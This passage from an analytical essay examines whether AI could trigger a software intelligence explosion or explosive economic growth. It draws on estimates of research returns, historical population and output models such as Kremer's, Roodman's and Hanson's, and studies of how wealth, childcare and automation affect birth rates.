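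| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (early training, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (early training, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (early training, all models) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The published growth rates are thus compatible with anything from growth that quickly fades to an explosion faster than Shulman's. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reached a similar conclusion from separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges also extended below it. They warned that the data on both effort and results were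 very imperfect.

Researchers can't measure software efficiency directly, so they calculate how much of the rise in capability extra computing power can explain and attribute the rest to software. That remainder can include gains from other sources, such as the training data that companies buy. Published staff numbers are an imprecise measure of research effort because they include people who do no research.

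Some forecasts also rely on guesses. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one estimate in Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* came from asking five employees of AI labs. The reader accepted crude estimates but feared that presenting them formally would make them look like evidence.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary on AI policy, illustrates how widely reasonable guesses can differ about the effect of adding researchers. It cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that human researchers make a lab's software about four times as efficient each year. With ten times as many researchers, the yearly gain might be ten times as large (described as unlikely), twice as large, or only 20% larger. These outcomes correspond to a λ of 1, 0.3 and 0.08 in the research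 equation. In the simplest form of the model, where λ equals r, even the highest of these values only just reaches the threshold.

### Whether scarce chips stop the loop

Testing an idea in AI research often requires training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold, they would have a hundred times as many ideas to test with the same number of chips.

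How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily research labour can replace experiments. Suppose the two are equally important at first, and labour then increases a hundredfold while the computing power for experiments stays the same. Total research effort doubles if σ is one half, rises tenfold if σ is 1, and rises thirtyfold if σ is 2. With σ at one half, adding even more labour would not help much, so the loop stops whatever the value of r.

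In the middle case, where σ is 1, the strength of the loop is r multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' pay. With that share, r would have to be above about 3 for the strength to exceed 1, and only the highest value in the table of estimates is that large.

Forethought nevertheless holds that software improvements alone could be enough for rapid and accelerating progress. This would require AI researchers to learn more from the same chips. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, better researchers waste fewer experiments on bad ideas, and many ideas can be tried on small models.

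Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, take seriously the possibility that computing for experiments will run short. Some evidence suggests that small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software gains have been much bigger for large models than for small ones, so an idea might look useless in a small test and help only in a large training run. In the extreme case, better software would add nothing until companies had enough chips to use it.

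The chip boom might have caused that pattern, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies had little reason to look for methods suited to small training runs while their supply of chips was multiplying. If the supply stopped growing, human or AI researchers might look for such methods and find them.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven others, calls their findings inconclusive. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an experiment. If small tests are good enough, experiments have become cheaper along with chips. If a useful test must be a constant fraction of the size of a leading model, experiments have become more expensive, because the training runs of leading models grow four- to fivefold a year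 and chip prices have not fallen nearly as fast. The same purchases can therefore make σ look high or low, depending on which assumption is used.

A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive, so they offer the cheap alternative of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Until someone collects such data, a software-only explosion is possible, but no measurement of σ supports it.

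### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the feedback from AI systems to AI progress is today, while people still work alongside AI systems on research. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham explain that some people use the phrase for any such feedback, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or a process with no human involvement.

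Their own criterion is "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are sufficient to speed up progress even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stop growing. For this to happen, three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Splitting the loop this way lets researchers estimate each part from its own data.

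Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many tests. Based on past models, the elasticity of capability with respect to software efficiency appears to be about 6.5 (with capability defined as the exponential of the index), so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score.

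They have almost no direct evidence for the middle quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be for each doubling of software efficiency to take no longer than the last. It would have to be about 15% more research effort for each point on the index, so that a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

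The real figure seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and at that rate each doubling of software efficiency raises research effort by a little under half. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points.

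Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback seems to be getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining. Two of their cautions reinforce this conclusion. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a gain in engineers' productivity produces a smaller gain in total research effort because research also needs computing power.

The feedback could also be stronger than estimated. The three quantities multiply to about 0.56 if r is 1, but to about 1.2 if software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled during the last four or five points alone, the feedback has already reached the threshold. Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. It is reasonable evidence that no runaway acceleration was under way by mid-2026, but weak evidence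 about how far off one is.

### How an acceleration could fizzle

A product above 1 today might not stay above 1, because AI systems may be able to improve only some of the steps in building a model. Progress would then speed up for a while and stall until AI could also improve the remaining steps, which act like Jones's weak links. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are very likely.

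Some improvements are also limited in size. If software already uses the chips at 50% of their capacity, research can at most double its speed. AI is expected to help most where results are easy to check, such as in speeding up existing code, and less where checking requires a long training run, such as in designing a new model. Early tests of AI systems on research tasks also suggest that the systems find the easy improvements quickly but then gain much less from further spending than people do.

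Data could run short as well. Some apparent software progress may come from better data, and filtering poor text out of the training data seems to help only once. Companies can produce other kinds of data, including practice tasks for training, and AI systems may help design them.

An acceleration could also be narrow, with AI systems becoming extremely good at mathematics, coding and optimising AI software but improving much more slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. It would lend little support to the expectation that machines will build machines, because running a mine or a chip plant is messy work.

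If software alone is not enough, revenue from AI matters because it pays for more chips. Whitfill and Cunningham's co-authors include this loop in a larger version of the model, where its strength adds to the software loop's. The revenue loop already operates in individual companies, but it is slower and easier to interrupt than the software loop. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

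Whitfill and Cunningham do not find overwhelming evidence for any of these limits. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect such an acceleration. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Riley Harris has summarised, addresses an extreme version in which machines become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within months or years. Thorstad thinks this claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he does not find it.

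Several of Thorstad's objections also appear in the models: good ideas become harder to find, some part of the process may be a bottleneck, and materials, energy and money are finite. In a discussion of Harris's summary, one commenter replied that growth models such as Erdil and Besiroglu's predict hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns. Another answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, but counted them among several reasons for doubt that a good positive argument would have to overcome.

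The first commenter is right that diminishing returns do not settle the question, since r already accounts for them. But in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output has to be reinvested in more machines, which takes years. Thorstad argues against an explosion that could happen much faster, and the model's result does little to support that kind of explosion.

Commenters also thought he overstated bottlenecks. One argued that a company short of data can develop software that needs less data or use computing power to generate more. This is a fair objection to counting every scarce input as a separate obstacle, but it amounts to claiming that σ is high, and Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure σ was inconclusive.

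Thorstad's argument about hardware is weaker because the strength of the loop does not depend on the scale used for intelligence. He notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. The Epoch index also rises by the same amount each time computing power doubles, but the loop is self-sustaining if each rise adds enough research effort.

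Thorstad is more convincing about the positive arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more intelligent than the average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design hardly anything of the kind. Thorstad replies that this example shows the rule holding at only one level of intelligence, and the argument depends on it holding at every level. Harris adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design a computer.

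The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. In fact the effort had grown enormously, so the returns to research were far lower than he assumed.

One commenter argued instead that people are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves, so intelligence far above the human level must be possible. That may be true, but it doesn't show how quickly machines would reach it.

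Thorstad's point about Chalmers also applies to r. An estimate based on the past few years describes research in those years, and r could be quite different after another ten doublings. This is a serious problem for predictions of unlimited intelligence, but it matters less for the more modest claim that AI progress could accelerate for a while, because ten doublings are already a thousandfold improvement.

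## The historical record of population and technology

Estimates of r for AI research rest on a few years of data. The record of human population and technology covers thousands of years, though much of it is guesswork. It shows the fastest rates at which human populations have grown. Economists have also used it to test whether more people bring faster technological change, the loop that AI systems would have to restart.

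### The fastest-growing populations

A population's long-run growth rate depends on how many daughters replace each woman and how long that takes:

growth rate = ln(surviving daughters per woman) / length of a generation

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a surviving daughter is one who lives through her own childbearing years, and the length of a generation is the average age at which mothers give birth. If each woman has three surviving daughters and generations last 28 years, the population grows at ln(3)/28, or about 3.9% a year, and doubles in just under 18 years.

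A few real populations have grown about this fast.

| Population | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hutterites in North America, 1880–1950 | 4.2% | 16 years |
| Kenya, around 1980 | about 3.8% | 18 years |
| Amish in North America, recent decades | about 3.5% | 20 years |
| World, 1968 | 2.1% | 33 years |

The Hutterites are a Protestant group who farm communally in Canada and the northern United States. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer traced the group's growth from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, almost entirely through births. Married women had more than ten children on average. The Hutterites had modern medicine, enough land for new colonies and a religious objection to contraception, and each colony shared the cost of raising its children. Their birth rate has since fallen substantially.

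Kenya's population as a whole grew at close to the same rate. Women there were having nearly eight children each in the late 1970s, after medicine had reduced child mortality. The Amish have somewhat smaller families, and some of their children leave the community. World population growth never came near these rates. By Open Philanthropy's figures, it peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

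Shulman's ceiling of about 4% a year is therefore close to the record for real populations, but it is not a strict biological limit. If every woman had ten children who all survived, the formula would give growth of about 5.7% a year and a doubling time of 12 years, though no sizeable population has grown that fast.

Even at the record rate, population would grow as fast as the economy does today. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If population had also doubled in those 19 years, the average person would have become no richer, unless the extra people or their machines had made the economy grow faster.

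In the time a human population growing at 3.9% a year takes to double, a stock of machines that doubled every year would grow about 200,000-fold. A stock that doubled every five years would grow nearly twelvefold.

### What longer lives or artificial wombs would change

Longer lives have little effect on the growth rate, because the years after a woman's last birth do not appear in the formula. If people lived to 160 instead of 80 and the number of births each year stayed the same, the population would eventually double and then stop growing. Even if nobody died, a total fertility rate of 1.5 would not sustain growth, because each generation would be about three quarters the size of the one before, and all the generations together would never reach four times the size of the first.

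Later childbearing slows growth. If women have three surviving daughters at an average age of 38 instead of 28, growth falls from 3.9% to 2.9% a year, and the doubling time rises from 18 years to 24. A longer fertile life would raise growth only a little, because the extra births would come late. If women had three daughters at around 28 and medicine let them have another three at around 60, growth would rise from 3.9% to about 4.7% a year, counting each birth at the mother's actual age. Six daughters at around 28 would give 6.4%.

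Artificial wombs could raise the number of daughters without adding to the burden of pregnancy, though nobody has yet brought a human baby to term outside a body. Children would still have to grow up before having their own. If generations stayed 28 years long, ten surviving daughters per woman would make the population grow by 8.2% a year and double about every eight and a half years. A hundred daughters would only double the growth rate, to 16.4%, because the rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of daughters.

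The formula would break down only if clinics used stored eggs and sperm and machines raised the children. New births would then not have to wait for the previous children to grow up, and the human population could in principle grow as fast as the number of artificial wombs and machine carers. Someone would have to decide to create children on that scale, which is very different from parents wanting larger families.

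### Kremer's long series and his separated landmasses

Kremer's model implies that the population's growth rate rose in proportion to its size while people lived near subsistence. Kremer (1993) tested this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* with estimates of world population since one million BC.

By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, so it took at least 95,000 years to double. Growth then averaged 0.037% a year until the year 1, which doubles population in about 1,900 years, and 0.073% from then until 1600, which doubles it in about 950. In the 1960s the doubling time was 34 years.

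Kremer found that population grew faster when it was larger, and that in most versions of the test the fitted line showed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The same pattern appeared in three other scholars' estimates of world population, and in Europe, China and India taken separately. The exceptions were mostly disasters, such as the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's people, and the Mongol conquests, which cut China's population from 115 million to 86 million.

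Population and technology can rise together without one causing the other, so Kremer also compared regions that had different populations and no contact with each other. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World. If all four regions had started with similar technology and population density, the largest would have had the most people and therefore the most inventors. By 1500 it should have had the best technology and the densest population.

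Kremer chose the rate of invention so that the model matched the Old World exactly, and then calculated the densities it implied elsewhere.

| Landmass | Area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density implied by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by choice) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

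The ranking by technology follows the ranking by area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australia had hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked tools that mainland Australians used, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a much smaller island nearby, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if population made no difference, the four inhabited landmasses would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

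This is the most ingenious evidence for the loop, but it consists of only five observations. The odds also hold only if nothing else about a large landmass helps technology advance. Eurasia, regardless of how many people live there, has more plant and animal species to domesticate than Tasmania. The model's estimate for the Americas is also about six times too low, and it matches the Old World only with a much higher rate of invention per person than Kremer's long series supports.

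Separate evidence supports the half of the loop in which technology increases population. The economists Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500. More advanced technology and more productive land were associated with denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards. Better farming led to larger populations in that period, a relationship that later ended.

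### Roodman's date for infinite output

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used the value of world output instead of population. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) and ends at about $74 trillion in 2019.

A curve in which the growth rate rises with output fits the series very well. In Roodman's fit, the growth rate rises slightly faster than the square root of output, so an economy four times as large grows a little more than twice as fast. If the curve is extended, world output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and infinity in 2047. Output would have had to grow about 11% a year from 2019 to reach $500 trillion in 2037, but it has grown roughly 3% a year on average in the seven years since 2019.

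Smooth curves leave out plagues and wars, so Roodman built a second version of his model in which random shocks carry forward into later growth. In his account for Open Philanthropy, he describes simulating thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BC. Some reached infinite output by 3000 BC, others had not by the year 5000, and the median date was 1527. When he started from actual output in 2019 instead, the median was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never reaching infinity was negligible.

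Roodman also tested how well the model predicted each data point from the earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the model's simulated outcomes, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break than the smooth curve allows. All four data points since 1990 were low relative to the model's forecasts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly reports that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend.

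In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke. The forecast soon failed, as the population growth rate peaked in 1968. The world now has a little over eight billion people, five weeks before the predicted date.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either, but he shows that the acceleration follows from ordinary economics once output can improve technology. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. If a generation reinvests enough to double all four, the extra labour, capital and skills double output, and the better technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each of the four from 2 to 6. Output is then 6 × 6, or 36,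 so it grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

The example does not include anything that could run out. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy depletes, the simulated economy took off, exhausted them and collapsed, even though its past was similar to the original version's. Roodman concludes that the human economy is unstable and could either explode or shrink, and a curve fitted to the past cannot reasonably support a more specific conclusion.

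### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with abrupt changes between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted world output over two million years with three "modes" (hunting, farming and industry), each growing at a constant rate. A faster mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, barely affects the total for a long time, and then quickly comes to dominate it.

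Hanson gave approximate speeds in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The number of hunters doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15. Farming was thus some 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry 60 times as fast as farming. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's article says a week to a month, which is faster than his own ratios imply.)

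He also tried to guess when the next jump would come. By his count, output doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, so a new mode already seemed overdue. This is a very weak basis for a date, because it rests on two completed eras and there is no known reason why eras should last for a similar number of doublings.

The modes still help explain how fast growth could begin without anyone noticing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When it made up a hundredth of the economy, it would add only about half a percentage point to yearly growth, which is within the normal variation from year to year. When it made up a tenth, it would add about five points, and one or two years later about ten.

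### Guesswork in the ancient data

Kremer and Hanson both rely on population estimates for periods without censuses. For the hunting era, scholars have typically multiplied the area people inhabited by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Growth in these estimates may show only that people moved into empty continents, not that their tools improved. Hanson (2000) complained that Kremer's figures for before 10,000 BC came from a forty-year-old article that was not peer-reviewed and gave no sources.

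The figures for the farming era are not much more reliable. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph. The historian Sean Manning, quoted in Andrew Gelman's *Flipping the Narrative in ‘Slouching Towards Utopia’* (2025), sees little point in estimating the world's population in 6000 BC. Scholars' estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 still differ by a factor of five, and scholars took decades to agree on the Roman Empire's population to within a factor of two. Where good local records exist, as for medieval England, Manning finds that population and wages rose and fell in cycles.

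Errors of this size can determine whether growth appears to accelerate between the invention of farming and 1500, as the alternative estimates in Kremer's appendix show. His main source puts world population at 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. That implies growth of about 0.06% a year over those 1,500 years, compared with 0.04% over the previous 10,000. John Durand's estimates for the same years are 300 million and 510 million. With those, and the same starting population of four million in 10,000 BC, growth was about 0.04% a year in both periods and slightly slower in the second.

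Garfinkel concludes that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence this was part of a much older trend. A single transition fits the data at least as well as a longer trend does. When he fitted a flexible curve to the population data up to 1700, he could not rule out a constant growth rate. He also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates the role of innovation in farming societies.

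Christiano agreed that the data between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use, but he thought that excluding them changed little, because growth was still faster in the farming era than before it, and faster again after 1500. He also argued that a smooth curve with random shocks is simpler than three separate growth modes. Each extra mode adds a growth rate and a starting date, and a model with enough modes will fit almost any data. Three constant rates also fit the centuries since 1500 badly, because the growth rate kept rising for most of that period.

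Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries need not follow a simple formula. He noted that the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, a one-off event that no general theory of growth would predict, probably caused much of the population growth after 1500.

Garfinkel's argument about the data is stronger, and it considerably weakens Kremer's long series. It affects forecasts less than it seems to. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if industry was a new mode of growth, an even faster one could conceivably follow. Both readings rule out the idea that growth rates never change much, but they don't establish when or whether growth rates will change again.

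When forecasting the next few years, Davidson gives more weight to the steady 2% growth of recent times, for which the data are good. When forecasting further ahead, he gives more weight to the long acceleration, in which growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

### Growth and research since the 1950s

The data for recent decades are good enough to divide growth among its causes. Charles Jones has done this for the United States, where output per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s.

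| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Better-educated workers | 0.5 |
| Fewer barriers keeping able people out of skilled jobs | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Population growth supplies only 15% of the total, but it is the only item in the table that could continue indefinitely. Years of schooling and the share of people with jobs both have upper limits. If the other items stopped contributing, growth would fall to 0.3% a year.

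Only about 1% of Americans work in research, and if that share grew by 2% a year, it would take 90 years to reach 6%. Other countries have even more room to train researchers. Jones's table therefore does not show that a slowdown is close.

But progress per researcher has been falling. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip had grown at a steady rate of about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but keeping this up took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as it had at the start. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had, if anything, slowed. Bloom and his co-authors found the same pattern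 in crop yields and medicine.

The results vary widely by field and decade, so they are an unreliable guide to the next century. Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort. A chip company's research budget pays for many improvements besides fitting in more transistors, which could explain some of the apparent fall in productivity. But the fall is so large and appears in so many fields that measurement error is unlikely to explain all of it.

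The r of about one third in the growth models comes from this work. At that value, a research workforce growing by 4% a year, close to the fastest recorded human population growth, would improve technology by about 1.3% a year. The first, third and fourth rows of Jones's table add up to the same rate, so people multiplying as fast as the Hutterites once did would only keep progress at its recent pace. If AI copies could do all the research and their number doubled every year, technology would improve by about 23% a year at the same r.

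## Studies of what wealth, free time and machine help do to birth rates

The populations that have doubled in under 20 years had six to ten children per woman. Many rich countries now have about 1.5. Machines can make the human population grow rapidly only if abundance leads people to choose much larger families.

Economists usually think about the choice to have children in the way Gary Becker proposed in 1960. Parents want children and can afford more of them when their income rises, but raising children takes time that parents could have spent earning. When wages double, each child costs twice as much in lost earnings. Low birth rates in rich countries therefore don't prove that money discourages people from having children. Money that people receive without working is a cleaner test, because it doesn't change what they could earn in an hour.

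### Money that nobody worked for

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families?*, followed Swedish lottery players aged 18 to 44 for up to ten years after a draw. They compared only players who had the same chance of a given prize, such as people who held the same number of tickets in the same month, so the winners within each group were random. The sample has 88,124 observations, but about 90% are small prizes or non-winners. The 156 prizes above 2.5 million kronor account for about a third of the statistical information.

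Results are per million kronor won, or about $140,000. At 2% interest, that sum would pay about 61,000 kronor a year for 20 years, a third of the median Swedish adult's disposable income in 2010. The effects for men and women together were as follows.

| Years after the draw | Average number of children born since | Extra children per million kronor | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 17% |
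| 5 | 0.21 | 0.029 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.033 | 8% |

Nearly all the extra children were born within five years, so some winners may have had children sooner rather than more children. The estimates are too imprecise to tell.

Men who won the lottery had 0.056 more children per million kronor after ten years, an increase of 14%, though the margin of error reaches almost to zero. The estimates for women were positive but smaller, and both those estimates and the gap between the sexes could be due to chance. The gap was widest among winners over 35, an age when many women can no longer conceive, and Cesarini and colleagues found no significant gap among younger winners. When they combined their results with those of earlier lottery studies, they found strong evidence that unearned wealth raises births.

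The effect is small compared with what rapid population growth would require. At 0.033 children per million kronor, raising a country's fertility rate from 1.5 to 2.1 would take about 18 million kronor, or $2.5 million, per adult. The sum might be half that if both partners in a couple received it, and people who were rich from the age of 20 might respond more than people who won at 40. Such sums might be possible in an economy that grows a hundredfold. The calculation assumes that the tenth million has as much effect as the first, and few prizes were large enough to test that.

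A lottery win also differs from a boom because it makes one man richer relative to other men. Winning a million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, or 30%, and the effect seemed to be concentrated among men with below-median incomes. The researchers estimate that changes in marriage account for 20% to 40% of men's extra children. If machines made every man richer, none would gain an advantage over the others, so part of this effect would disappear.

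Wealth can also lead to divorce. Married women who won a million kronor were about twice as likely to divorce within two years, though not within ten. The increase came from women with below-median incomes, some of whom may have already wanted to leave and could now afford to.

Alaska's oil dividend is closer to the universal payments that Altman and others discuss. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident, including newborns, a yearly share of its oil wealth. The first payment was $1,000, worth about $2,600 in 2018 money. *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility* (Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly, 2020) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. Between 1983 and 1988, Alaska had 11.3 more births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 than this mix, a rise of 13% on Alaska's earlier average. Births to teenagers did not change, while births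 to women aged 35 to 44 rose by 16%.

The result is surprisingly large compared with Sweden's. A few thousand dollars a year per household seems to have raised births about as much as $140,000 did for Swedish men. One possible reason is that each baby in Alaska also receives a dividend, which partly offsets the cost of raising the child. If the payments had kept the value of the first, a child would have received about $47,000 by age 18, a fifth of what the US government estimated a middle-income couple spends on raising one. But the next three dividends were each less than half the first, which makes a 13% effect harder to believe.

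The comparison with other states is also weak. The mix of states tracked Alaska poorly before 1982, and the same method gave a better match for about 85% of the other states. An oil pipeline had drawn migrants to Alaska in the 1970s, and births per 1,000 women rose from 80 in 1976 to 95 in 1982, then fell. The dividend is claimed to have kept them from falling further, but that effect is difficult to separate from the end of the pipeline boom.

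Singh, writing in *Economics & Human Biology*, knew of only one other American evaluation of how such unconditional payments affect births, and it also used Alaska. That study found that the payments raise the birth rate once they reach a certain level, according to Jilani, in *Can a universal basic income solve America’s baby bust?*

Yonzan and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound for any larger basic income. This doesn't follow if parents were responding to the child's own dividend, because a basic income paid only to adults wouldn't give them that incentive. The dividend was also too small to free people from work. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, found that it left employment unchanged and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

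### Help with children and housework

Public childcare lowers the cost of raising a child, as a robot nanny might. In Germany, Stefan Bauernschuster, Timo Hener and Helmut Rainer compared districts that quickly expanded childcare for children under three with districts that expanded it slowly. They found that ten more places per hundred children raised births by about 3%. In Norway, Ronald Rindfuss and colleagues estimated that women would have 0.5 to 0.7 more children on average if there were childcare places for 60% of preschool children rather than none.

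The Norwegian figure nearly equals the gap between a fertility rate of 1.5 and one of 2.1. Yet Norway now offers nearly every small child a childcare place, and its fertility rate is around 1.4. Childcare can raise births while other changes lower them by more. It also replaces a parent only during working hours.

Washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners cut the time women spent on housework in the twentieth century. Economists have credited these machines with helping women into paid jobs, and some have also credited them with the baby boom after the Second World War. Martha Bailey and William Collins tested that second idea in the United States and found that births rose less in counties where electricity and appliances spread most. The Amish, who restrict such machines, also had a baby boom.

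AI could take over more of this work. Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI researchers in Japan and the United Kingdom how much of the time people spend on 17 domestic tasks machines could save within ten years. The average answer was 39%, with 44% for housework and only 28% for care (reported in Adserà 2025, *Artificial intelligence and fertility*). AI specialists may know little about looking after a toddler, so these are rough guesses. They still suggest that machines will help parents less with care, which depends most directly on the number of children, than with housework. Shulman's robot nanny is far beyond what the researchers expected in that time.

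### Citizens of the Gulf states

A few societies already live largely on other people's labour. Oil and gas revenue pays for public jobs, housing, schooling and health care for the citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign workers do most of the work in private firms, and many families employ foreign maids and nannies. In Qatar and the Emirates, citizens are only about a tenth of the population.

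National averages are misleading here. The fertility rate in the Emirates is below 1.5, but most women there are foreigners, who often stay for only a few years. Citizens typically had six or seven children in the 1970s and now have about three.

This evidence gives some support to both sides. The birth rate halved while citizens became rich and had cheap help at home, so wealth and help did not preserve large families. But three children per woman is still about twice the rate in many other rich countries, and enough to make a population grow by more than 40% each generation. Iran, which was much poorer, went from more than six children per woman to about two in roughly 20 years. This is consistent with oil wealth having slowed the decline, though the countries also differ in many other ways.

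The Gulf is an imperfect comparison for an economy run by AI, where birth rates could be lower or higher. Religion, early marriage and governments that want more citizens all support large families there, so a secular country with the same wealth might have fewer children. But Gulf families must pay, house and supervise their servants, while mature robots might cost almost nothing. Because most Gulf citizens who work still have jobs with fixed hours, their countries show how people behave with high incomes and affordable help, but not how they would behave if nobody needed to work.

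### When machines compete with parents for jobs

Gulf citizens have a right to share in oil money, but workers whom machines replace have no similar right to the wealth the machines produce unless a government creates one. Without one, the effect on births depends on which workers lose income.

Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella compared parts of the United States with different numbers of industrial robots in their factories. Where robots were more common, men's job prospects worsened and fewer couples married. Births shifted from married to unmarried mothers, but the total hardly changed. Other studies in Adserà's essay found that unemployment and unstable contracts reduce births, and that the loss of factory jobs lowered both marriage and fertility, especially among less educated men.

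These findings fit the Swedish ones. Money made men more likely to marry, and losing good jobs made them less likely to.

AI may affect different people than robots did. Adserà cites an International Monetary Fund report that found that women and better-educated workers are more likely to hold jobs exposed to AI, though many of those jobs may benefit from it. If women's wages rose relative to men's, couples would have more money, but mothers would lose more pay by taking time off work. She considers the overall effect on births uncertain.

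AI may not give parents more time. In one study that Adserà cites, workers whose skills complement AI worked longer hours, partly because they got more done per hour and partly because employers could monitor them more closely. AI could also make it easier to work from home, which can free parents from commuting but leave them on call all day.

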